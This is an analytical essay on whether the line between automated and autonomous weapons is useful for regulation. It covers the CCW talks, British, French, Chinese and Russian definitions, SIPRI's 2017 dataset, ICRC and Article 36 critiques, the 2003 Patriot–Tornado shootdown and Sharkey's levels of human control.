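# Is the line between automated and autonomous weapons meaningful for regulation?

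## What the terms mean and which existing weapons are in question

In the widest common usage, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to ban such weapons, restrict them or leave them to existing law, and they still disagree about which weapons the term covers. Some governments distinguish "automated" weapons, which follow preset rules in response to sensor inputs, from "autonomous" ones, and want any new rule to exempt the automated ones.

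A definition determines which weapons a ban or restriction covers, and a narrow one may cover none now in service. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared twelve official definitions and found that some describe machines nobody has built. France's definition is explicit about this. A government can support a ban on such machines without giving up any weapons. Even a single condition can exclude existing weapons. Wyatt notes in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that if a weapon counts only when nobody can stop it after activation, the definition excludes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that aims and fires by itself but that its crew can override.

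A broad definition has the opposite problem, because it would cover weapons that steer themselves to a target, which armies have used since the Second World War. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) thought that a definition covering wide swathes of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", because the concern is about future weapons, and autonomous weapons, whatever they turn out to be, generally do not exist yet. That is a judgement about what a rule is for, and accepting it means already deciding that most existing weapons should fall outside the rule.

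The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members first discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in May 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the discussions since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block wording that would cover its existing weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists this among the most prominent criticisms of the process, but adds that an agreement without the large military powers would achieve little. The group's mandate ran to 2026, and states adopted a text in September of that year.

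### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Much of the vocabulary comes from Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons before moving to CNAS. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, written after the 2014 meeting, he traced part of the confusion there to the use of one word for three different things: the task a machine performs, its relation to the person in charge, and its complexity.

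A machine is autonomous only with respect to a particular function. A cruise missile flies itself to its target, but a person chose the target. Weapons involve many functions, from tracking an object to timing the detonation. The debate concentrates on identifying, selecting and engaging a target, often called the critical functions.

A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for them to approve the next step, "on the loop" if it carries on by itself while they watch and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if it carries on and nobody can intervene. For weapons, Scharre and Horowitz apply these terms specifically to the choice of target. On their account, a missile that nobody can recall still has a human in the loop if a person chose its target. US policy calls such a weapon semi-autonomous.

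The words automatic, automated and autonomous describe how complex a machine is. An automatic device gives a simple, mechanical response to its surroundings; Scharre's examples are toasters, trip wires and mines. An automated system, such as a programmable thermostat, follows more elaborate rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could predict directly from reading the code, such as a robot that has taught itself to walk.

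These dimensions vary independently. A mine and a toaster are about equally simple, and both work with nobody in the loop, but they perform very different tasks. So a very simple weapon can leave a person with no say over what it hits, and a very sophisticated one can wait for approval before every shot.

The categories along the scale of complexity also lack clear boundaries, as CNAS (2015) said in a presentation to the CCW. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that some experts regard autonomous systems merely as more intelligent automated ones. Others see a difference in kind. They say that anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output, whereas an autonomous system works out its own course of action from a general aim. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought the distinction conceptually useful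 but found that in practice people have had trouble measuring where a given system falls.

Few if any of the weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined would count as autonomous under the stricter usage. Since the 1970s, target-recognition software has worked by comparing a sensor reading with stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine, and looking for a match. The readings that a weapon treats as a target make up its target profile. A person defines this profile in advance, and the software they describe could not add to it after launch. Machine learning for target recognition was still experimental in 2017.

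### How five kinds of weapon find a target

An influence mine is a sea mine that explodes when a ship passes close enough, without contact. Its sensor measures a change that a hull causes in the surrounding water, usually in the magnetic field, noise or pressure, and the mine detonates when the reading crosses a threshold or fits a stored pattern. Boulanin and Verbruggen illustrate the simplest kind of control system with a landmine that follows a similar rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. A person chooses where to lay an influence mine, when to arm it and how to set the trigger, but the sensor determines which ship sets it off, possibly months later. Scharre reports that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out because they are simple and predictable and stay where they are laid. He treats the encapsulated torpedo mine differently because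 it releases a torpedo that pursues a nearby ship, which gives it much more freedom of movement. Russia and China had one in service when he wrote.

With a homing missile that locks on before launch, a person picks the individual target. Scharre and Horowitz work through the case of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see:

- A computer reports a radar contact to the pilot.
- The pilot weighs the contact's altitude and speed, any identification signal it gives and the general situation, and decides whether to attack.
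- The pilot's aircraft passes data on that contact to the missile and launches it.
- The missile's seeker follows the target's heat or radar signature and corrects the course until impact.

The missile's seeker steers it and must distinguish the target from decoys. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch without further input, and the pilot cannot call it back, but it still pursues the aircraft that the pilot chose.

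Other missiles leave the aircraft before their seekers have found anything. They fly to a point, switch on the seeker and lock on to an object that fits the target profile. In ordinary use a person still chooses the target, because the pilot aims and times the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view. The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War worked in roughly this way. The submarine's crew fired it at a ship they had found, and it ran straight for 400 metres before it began to steer by the noise of the ship's propeller.

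Locking on after launch also allows a much looser instruction. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile to which the operator assigns an area and a type of target instead of a particular vehicle. The operator judges beforehand whether the area might contain civilians or friendly forces, and sets limits such as altitude and minimum flight time. The missile then searches with radar, reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings, and strikes an armoured vehicle that its sensor and program have selected. Knowing that a missile locks on after launch is therefore not enough to tell whether the operator chose the specific target.

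Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that stays in the air over an area until it finds something to strike. It is built to destroy air-defence radars. The launch crew chooses the area, the kinds of radar that count as targets and the moment of launch. Harpy then flies to the area, switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions and dives into a transmitter that meets the criteria. Programmed rules may rank the possible targets so that it attacks secondary ones if the preferred ones do not appear. The original model can search for about two hours, and the later Harpy NG for nine. The crew expects there to be radars in the area but does not know which ones Harpy will hit.

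According to Scharre, Harpy's seeker may work just like an ordinary anti-radar missile's. Harpy differs in its longer flight, probably in its wider field of view, and in what the person launching it has in mind. It is also unusual among loitering munitions, since Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most are remotely controlled. When Azerbaijan used the related Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, its forces reportedly kept a person in the loop.

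Phalanx is a close-in weapon, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies within a set range. The gun fires only at objects that pass all three checks. When several threats arrive together, guns of this type generally fire at the most imminent first. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can adjust the speed limits. Once the mode is on, the radar and the program determine what to shoot at and when. A person supervises and can stop the gun, though Scharre warns that with defences of this sort the operator may notice a malfunction only after the system has fired at the wrong thing. Horowitz (2016) reported that more than two dozen militaries besides that of the United States used close-in weapons. Many variants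 of these weapons have an automatic mode.

In all five cases the sensor detects only whether a narrow physical condition is met, but whether an attack is lawful depends on more than that. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

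Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that target-recognition systems cannot make these assessments. At most, the systems apply distinction crudely by ignoring whatever does not fit the target profile, and they cannot detect whether civilians are standing next to an object that does. A person therefore has to make the assessments in advance, and the weapons differ in how far in advance. A pilot with a locked-on missile has to assess one aircraft for the missile's short flight. Harpy's crew has to assess every radar of a certain kind across an area for two hours or more, and whoever lays a mine has to assess the ships that may come near it for as long as it stays armed.

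### What SIPRI counted in 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen also tried to count such systems. They compiled a dataset of military systems that twelve large arms-producing countries had fielded or were developing and that had at least one autonomous function, whether for movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other systems or self-maintenance. They drew on industry guides, press reports, company websites, interviews and YouTube videos, looked for three independent sources on each system, and graded the reliability of what they found. They say that many entries were hard to verify and that the dataset is not comprehensive. In April 2017 it held 381 systems, of which 175 were weapons, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear.

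Autonomy supported some part of the targeting process in 154 of the systems. In 50 of these, the software helped a human operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 31 also used it as an aid, but open sources did not show whether they could fire by themselves. A further 24 were surveillance systems with no known weapons. The remaining 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement.

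It would be easy to take 49 as the number of such weapons in service, and that would be a mistake. The study's appendix reaches the figure only with cancelled and unfinished projects included:

| Type | Systems listed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 19 | One still in development |
| Active protection (shoots down rockets and missiles approaching a vehicle) | 17 | Two still in development, several others without users |
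| Loitering munitions | 9 | Five cancelled; the other four all Israeli |
| Robotic sentry guns | 3 | One retired |
| Combat drones | 1 | Still in development |

That leaves about forty whose development was complete, some of which no army had acquired. Another reason to doubt the sentry guns is that, by the study's own account, two of the three reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes control.

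The general pattern seems more reliable than the total of 49. Most of these systems protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally under human supervision, and they fire by themselves only when a person would be too slow. Loitering munitions were the only offensive type in the dataset that could find and attack targets alone. But the dataset leaves out guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because mapping them would have required a separate study. It therefore omits the Brimstone missile, which was in service and selects its own target within an area.

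The count is also more than nine years old. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes ten systems from what it calls a new generation. The ten are examples of the variety among these systems and are not a new total.

Counts of countries with such weapons depended heavily on what researchers included. Scharre and Horowitz found at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defences able to fire under human supervision. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen found at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. New purchases probably explain little of that gap. Their SIPRI map also covers "semi-automatic" systems, and the oldest model they found still in use was a Soviet missile system from 1957.

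## The case for keeping automated weapons out of the definition

Britain uses Phalanx, which in automatic mode fires without anyone's approval, but tells Parliament that it has no fully autonomous weapons. This is consistent if "autonomous" means something much more capable than Phalanx. France, China and Russia have also kept existing weapons out of the category, each on different grounds.

### Britain: a machine that understands intent

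*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2011) gave the two definitions that shaped British policy for the next decade. An automated system responds to its sensors by following a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and what it perceives to choose among several courses of action, and it does not depend on human oversight, though oversight may still exist. The ministry expected an autonomous aircraft's overall activity to be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

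Harpy's crew gives it a list of radar signals to attack. An autonomous weapon in the British sense could take an order such as "keep this convoy safe" and work out for itself what threatened the convoy and how to respond.

The ministry's commentary set a stricter standard, under which autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would understand a situation as well as a human does. The ministry expected people to call systems with very complex control rules autonomous, but it wanted its own staff to keep calling them automated, however complex the rules became, as long as the systems followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

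Many systems therefore count as automated. The same document considers an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the controlling system could properly apply the law of armed conflict. It called this increasing automation in one paragraph and increasing autonomy in the next. It also thought "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably achievable already where targets stand out clearly, and cited data from Brimstone and from ALARM, an anti-radar missile. Both missiles follow rules, so the ministry did not use its own terms consistently.

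In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the ministry repeated both definitions almost word for word and tied them to policy. It said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that such weapons did not exist and might never exist. It added that commanders and politicians were "highly unlikely to want" them, because their own decisions would be limited. The ministry said Britain needed more automation instead.

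*Shifting definitions* (2018), by the British disarmament group Article 36, objects that such a promise could look progressive while leaving Britain free to build increasingly autonomous weapons. Wyatt doubts that any state would accept a weapon whose behaviour it could not predict. The ministry's best reply is a promise elsewhere in the 2017 doctrine that British weapons will always be under human control, which does not depend on the definition of autonomy. But the ministry explained that promise by pointing out that a person always sets the parameters of an automatic mode, and Harpy's launch crew does that too.

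A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence took up the criticism in April 2018. It called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments, said that it limited Britain's part in the international debate, and asked for a panel of experts to agree on a new one within eight months. The UK Government replied in June that the ministry had no plans to change the definition, and noted that the GGE had not yet agreed on one. This was a weak answer, because the committee had complained that the British definition was itself an obstacle to agreement.

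The government did change its position, but without saying the critics had been right. In June 2022 it published a policy based on human involvement instead of the machine's intelligence. The policy called weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, campaigners welcomed the recognition that some line existed but complained that the policy lacked detail. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine.

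The government's defence laboratory, Dstl, had meanwhile adopted a lower threshold for autonomy. According to POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for Parliament, Dstl defines autonomy as a system's use of AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. Such a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance. This definition does not mention understanding, and it deals better with machine learning. Under the older definitions, a weapon that has learned to recognise targets fits "automated" badly, because its behaviour may not be predictable from its rules, and it is not "autonomous", because it does not understand anyone's intent.

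By December 2023 the complaint in Parliament was instead that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons at all. A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, raised this objection and proposed a definition close to the common one. A weapon would be fully autonomous if, once activated, it could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without an operator. A weapon with less autonomy in these functions would be partially autonomous.

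The Ministry of Defence, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), declined to adopt any definition:

- People in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. The ministry called this a threat to British defence interests, at the worst possible time given Russia's war in Ukraine.
- The committee's wording concerns what a system could do and ignores the controls on it. A ban might therefore catch a system whose operators never let it act autonomously.
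- Adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while pursuing irresponsible uses themselves.

The point about controls seems the most substantial, because a definition based on capability would treat a defensive gun whose crew never uses its automatic mode the same as one whose crew always does. The worry about a ban is a different kind of objection, since it applies to any definition broad enough to cover a weapon Britain wants.

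In the debate that followed, Lord Browne said that peers had been left to make "a series of inferential leaps" about the government's approach (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). He understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous". As Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, NATO defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and an autonomous system as one that pursues desired goals, within defined parameters, by a "potentially unpredictable course of action". Browne objected that terms such as "goals" and "unpredictable" remained undefined. If he was right that the government uses this definition, Britain has dropped "understanding" as the test of autonomy and kept predictability.

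British usage has also loosened. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the ministry says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, but also explains how it will behave "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". In July 2026, the ministry said that the government was investing over £5 billion in autonomous systems over four years (UK Parliament, 2026). Britain now applies "autonomous" to systems it is buying, so its renunciation depends on the word "fully", which the ministry declined to define in 2024.

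### France: no link to the chain of command

France's 2016 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, describes LAWS as fully autonomous, with a "total absence of human supervision" and no communication or control link to the military chain of command. The machine carrying the weapon could move, adapt to its surroundings, choose a target and fire without anyone's approval.

France also expected such a system to teach itself, arguing that battlefields, especially cities, are too varied for programmers to foresee every situation. A machine would therefore have to learn in order to comply with IHL there. It could then select a target by criteria that nobody had set in advance, which would make it unpredictable. The argument implies a contrast with Phalanx, whose programmers could specify what an incoming missile looks like.

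Later French policy put the remaining weapons in their own category. France renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts lethal weapons that integrate some autonomy, which it also calls partially autonomous. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it argued for prohibiting weapons that lack human control and a responsible chain of command, and said that partially autonomous weapons can satisfy both requirements. This is a version of the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

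Taddeo and Blanchard object that definitions of this kind direct attention to imaginary machines and away from the problems of weapons that exist or soon will. They accept that setting limits early could put regulation ahead of the technology, but they consider this a paternalistic view of the regulator's role that might hamper innovation. France can answer that its second category also requires human control, so a weapon that is not "fully autonomous" still faces some restrictions. That makes its position stronger than Britain's was in 2017. The main disagreement is then about how much control the second category requires, and the definition of "fully autonomous" matters less.

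### China: five conditions at once

In April 2018 China became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to endorse a ban on using LAWS. The paper that it submitted to the GGE that month gave LAWS five basic characteristics:

| Characteristic | What China required | Weapons this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload sufficient to kill | Weapons built for less-than-lethal force and, on Wyatt's reading, those meant mainly for vehicles or munitions |
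| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire process of executing a task | Weapons that a person controls at any stage of the task |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | Phalanx and anything else that a supervisor can override |
| Indiscriminate effect | Killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Weapons that attack only what fits a target profile |
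| Evolution | Learning from the environment and expanding its own functions beyond human expectations | Every weapon with a fixed program |

China wrote that LAWS "should include but not be limited to" these five features. This most naturally means that a weapon must have all five to count. "Not be limited to" allows further conditions, which could only narrow the category. The word "task" is also vague. Wyatt points out that it could mean a single decision to use force, the acquisition of a target or a whole mission.

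An influence mine shows how much the combination excludes. It can kill, and for months nobody may control what sets it off. Even if nobody could switch it off and it could not tell a warship from a ferry, it would still fall outside the definition because it does not learn.

Taddeo and Blanchard cite a much broader 2011 definition from China's People's Liberation Army, which covers weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that distinguishes its targets would fail the fourth condition of the 2018 definition. Wyatt treats the 2018 announcement as an example of how a state can publicly support a ban while using a definition to influence which weapons others develop.

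His most direct objection is that, because of that fourth condition, China's definition covers only weapons that are already unlawful. IHL forbids any weapon that nobody can use discriminately. A specific ban could still be useful if it ended arguments about whether the general rule applies, as the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers does. But that protocol identifies the banned weapon by what its makers designed it to do. China's definition repeats the general legal test as one of its conditions, so the argument about whether a given weapon is indiscriminate would continue.

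In a July 2022 working paper, China kept the five characteristics but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It added a class of "acceptable" weapons, which may have a high degree of autonomy provided that they stay under human control, that people can suspend them at any time and that they comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. The change partly answers the complaint that China had nothing to propose for real weapons, but not Wyatt's objection, because the unacceptable weapons are still ones that the law already forbids. A weapon with a fixed program that nobody can recall after launch also fits neither class, because it does not evolve, as an unacceptable weapon must, and nobody can suspend it, as the acceptable class requires.

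### Russia: no examples, so no definition

Russia doubted that states needed an agreed definition yet. In a November 2017 working paper, it called the lack of working examples of LAWS the main problem in the discussion. It acknowledged that states had banned some weapons before anyone built them, but said LAWS were a far broader and more complex class that people understood only approximately. It therefore saw no justification for preventive restrictions.

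Russia also argued in the GGE that states should not single out existing highly automated systems for limits or bans. It said that automation lets these systems work effectively in fast-moving combat and strike accurately, and so helps them comply with IHL. Its description of LAWS covered only fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance", which excludes munitions regardless of how they find their targets.

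One objection is that whether any autonomous weapons exist yet depends on the definition. Once launched, Harpy selects and attacks radars without human input, so under a broad definition it has been an example for decades. Russia can reply that Harpy is merely automated, but that reply relies on a definition, and Russia maintains that none is needed. It would be more consistent for Russia to reply that the label makes no difference because existing law covers all of these weapons.

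In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's next review conference, Russia said its position had not changed, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. It held that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and said that LAWS could bring large advantages under IHL. It called human control an important element of compliance but said each state should decide what form that control takes. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. That criticism seems right as far as it goes, because if each state chooses its own form of control, two armies could use the same weapon under very different restrictions and both claim to comply.

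### The arguments they share

The strongest reason to separate automated weapons from autonomous ones concerns responsibility. Under the 2017 British doctrine, legal responsibility for an attack may lie with the government, the chain of command and the last person to order it. The ministry acknowledged that this assumes the weapon will behave predictably after the order. A commander who knows which sensor readings will trigger an attack can judge beforehand whether it is likely to be lawful, but cannot judge a plan the machine has yet to devise. France and NATO also associate autonomy with unpredictability. The ministry conceded, though, that predictability probably falls as missions and surroundings become more complex, and critics of the distinction rely heavily on that problem.

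States have decades of experience with automated weapons, which they lack for machines that choose their own course of action. Phalanx entered service in the 1980s, and the ministry reported in 2011 that some fully automated weapons had entered service after legal review. This experience comes mostly from weapons that shoot at incoming projectiles, so it is a weaker guide to weapons that search for targets. In a 2017 statement quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, Norway put "highly automatic" weapons already in use outside the category of fully autonomous ones because they operate within tight limits of space and time. That reasoning might not exclude a rule-following weapon that searched a wide area for hours.

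British forces in Afghanistan used C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence argued that a person could not respond in time, and that the damage C-RAM prevents in automatic mode justifies the expected harm to bystanders. In that mode it attacks only incoming projectiles, and its rounds self-destruct. Banning such a weapon would probably lead to more deaths, with no clear benefit to anyone.

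This is a good argument for exempting defences against incoming fire, but not for exempting every weapon that follows rules. Harpy follows its rules as strictly as C-RAM does, but it searches for targets. A treaty could exempt defensive systems by their function without distinguishing automated from autonomous weapons.

**Participation.** States with automated weapons will not join a treaty that bans them, and under the CCW's consensus rule they can prevent one. The British government added in 2024 that less responsible adversaries would ignore such a ban while others obeyed it. Britain, China and Russia all welcomed the adoption of the September 2026 text, which gives the argument some support. But their participation also weakened the text. Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations, after a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important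 paragraphs had disappeared. The text is also a set of elements for a possible instrument whose legal nature states left open, so it is weak evidence that the same governments would accept binding limits. And the argument would protect any weapons powerful states wanted to keep, including ones that did not follow predictable rules.

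## The case that the line is arbitrary

IHL requires the person who switches a weapon on to judge whether an attack will be lawful, which is hard to do without knowing what the weapon will hit, when and where. Critics of the distinction argue that this person faces the same problem whenever a sensor determines those things, whether the sensor is connected to a spring or to a neural network.

### The Red Cross definition

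The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, has developed this argument in most detail. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), completed in December 2025, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalized target profile. The mechanism can be simple and need not involve AI.

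By this definition, armies have used autonomous weapons for a long time. The ICRC includes mines, close-in weapons such as Phalanx, active protection systems on vehicles, certain loitering munitions, and munitions that fire when their own sensors detect a vehicle. It excludes weapons that merely navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already defined, and software that only advises a person.

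The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon, because people have to make every legal judgement before then. The user must be satisfied that any strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but points out that the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines already applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

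A weapon that follows fixed rules can still endanger civilians. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine with one meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off the first, but the second could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The two programs might be equally rigid, but a submarine is a military objective by nature, whereas a truck is one only while soldiers are using it, which a sensor can't detect from the truck's shape.

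People are a harder case still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to raise one can look much the same to a sensor, and the law protects only the one surrendering. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

### How a target profile matches the wrong object

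In *Target profiles* (2019), Article 36 divides weapons into two broad groups. With an ordinary gun or bomb, a person chooses where and when force will fall, whereas with a sensor-based weapon, a person chooses a kind of target and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever it detects a match. The designer has to translate "enemy soldier" or "tank" into something the sensor can measure, so the resulting target profile only approximates what the user wants to hit.

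The simplest example is an anti-personnel mine that explodes under a load of more than 10 kilograms. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but its target profile also fits civilians, many animals and every vehicle. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things weigh that much.

Article 36 also considers a weapon that targets the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles. If the developers tested the weapon only on armoured vehicles, they might tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, but a civilian car's engine could fit the target profile just as well. If the area contains five armoured vehicles and fifteen civilian ones, and the weapon strikes once, at the first engine it detects, the chance of hitting a military vehicle is one in four, assuming every engine is equally likely to be detected first.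 With forty-five civilian vehicles, the same weapon's chance falls to one in ten.

That weapon is perfectly predictable in the sense intended in the 2011 British doctrine. But the commander needs to predict which vehicle it will destroy, and that depends on the traffic.

Article 36 avoids the words "automatic" and "autonomous" because states apply both to weapons in which a sensor reading leads to force without a person assessing it. It still considers some of the arguments about predictability important, and would ban weapons that can change their own target profiles and weapons whose target profiles nobody can effectively understand. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and gives those that incorporate machine learning as a likely example.

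These bans would cover much of what NATO calls autonomous. So the critics accept that the distinction reflects an important difference, and "arbitrary" is probably too strong. They have a better case that a treaty should use predictability to help decide which weapons to ban, but not to exempt weapons from its rules altogether.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence published the conclusions of its board of inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

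Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they had to cover many missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's request for an identification signal, probably because of a fault on board. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, and much of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what they knew about other aircraft in the area. They believed they were under attack and fired. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

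On this account the software followed its rules. Someone who had studied them could have predicted that the software would classify an object on such a flight path as a missile, but the people responsible did not anticipate that a friendly aircraft would follow that path. This is an example of the engine-heat problem in a real weapon, and good evidence that fixed rules do not guarantee predictable results.

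It is weaker evidence against the distinction itself. The crew launched the missile, so the attack was not autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Defenders of the line can also say that fixed criteria are easier to inspect and tighten after an accident than criteria a machine has developed itself. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer automated weapons to less predictable ones, but it doesn't justify leaving automated weapons unregulated.

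### Why UNIDIR doubted technical definitions

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote to help the GGE, explains that operators can run Patriot manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically. The hardware is the same in each mode, which makes Patriot hard to classify by its technology.

The analysts thought that "automated" had a fairly clear meaning at the simple end of the scale, where a device follows the logic "if this, do that". They found firm lines harder to draw once they reached weapons like Phalanx, and gave several reasons why a technical definition would fail:

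- Autonomy is a characteristic that engineers can add to any weapon.
- An offensive weapon can be physically identical to a defensive one. A laser that shoots down drones can hit other targets if someone changes the conditions under which it may fire.
- Several components, none of which can select and attack a target alone, may be able to do so when connected.
- A self-driving supply convoy might carry a gun to protect itself. It could do what an autonomous weapon does and still escape the definition, because nobody designed it primarily as a weapon.
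- Definitions based on current technology go out of date, and underfunded treaty bodies may not revise them in time.

The GGE similarly reported in 2018 that a general threshold based on technical criteria alone could be difficult to set, because autonomy is a spectrum and people's understanding of it shifts as technology advances (quoted in Taddeo and Blanchard). UNIDIR (2023) later warned against confusing autonomy, meaning the latitude a system has in pursuing its goals, with intelligence, its ability to work out the best way to achieve them, although the British definition of 2011 had required both.

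A line drawn on a gradual scale can still be useful. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, though there is presumably nothing special about the number ten. The more serious problem is that complexity is the wrong measure, because the risk to civilians does not rise steadily with it. Mines are simpler than Phalanx and have generally done civilians far more harm.

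Whether a system keeps learning in the field looks like a sharper technical line than the rest. UNIDIR's analysts say that automated systems do not adapt, whereas a system that keeps learning in the field soon differs from the one that testers approved. But a rule aimed only at continued learning would miss a weapon that stopped learning before deployment, even if its developers cannot explain why it classifies objects as it does.

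Definitions based on function also have problems. The researcher Heather Roff, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether "select" in the Pentagon's definition really means "detect". UNIDIR noted that a functional definition might also cover too much, since many separate systems now contribute to choosing a target. It recommended that states first agree on the role they want people to keep, then identify the tasks that threaten it, and discuss technology last.

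### Regulating the person's role

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, proposed a scale that starts from the person. He distinguishes five levels of supervisory control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program suggests a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
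4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers the first level ideal and the second acceptable if the person has the time and information to deliberate. He rejects the other three. He objects to the third because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. The Patriot crew were at roughly this level in 2003, so the scale would identify a problem in that case that the ICRC's definition misses. Phalanx in automatic mode is at the fourth level and Harpy at the fifth. Sharkey has nonetheless treated defences against incoming projectiles as a separate class, because they do a narrow job in a structured setting under constant human supervision.

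The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey and three other academics founded in 2009, turned the idea into conditions for each attack. The commander or operator should understand the situation in the target area at the time of the attack and be able to notice and respond to changes since planning. They should take an active part in the decision, with enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and have a way to call off the attack quickly. Harpy's launch crew could not satisfy these conditions because they do not know which radar the weapon will attack.

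Two Dutch advisory bodies, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, required much less of an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). Their definition, which the Dutch government adopted, covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching "predefined criteria" without human intervention. A person must have decided to deploy it on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack once it is launched, a condition that excludes Phalanx. A weapon that follows fixed rules can therefore count as autonomous under the Dutch definition, though the British one excluded it.

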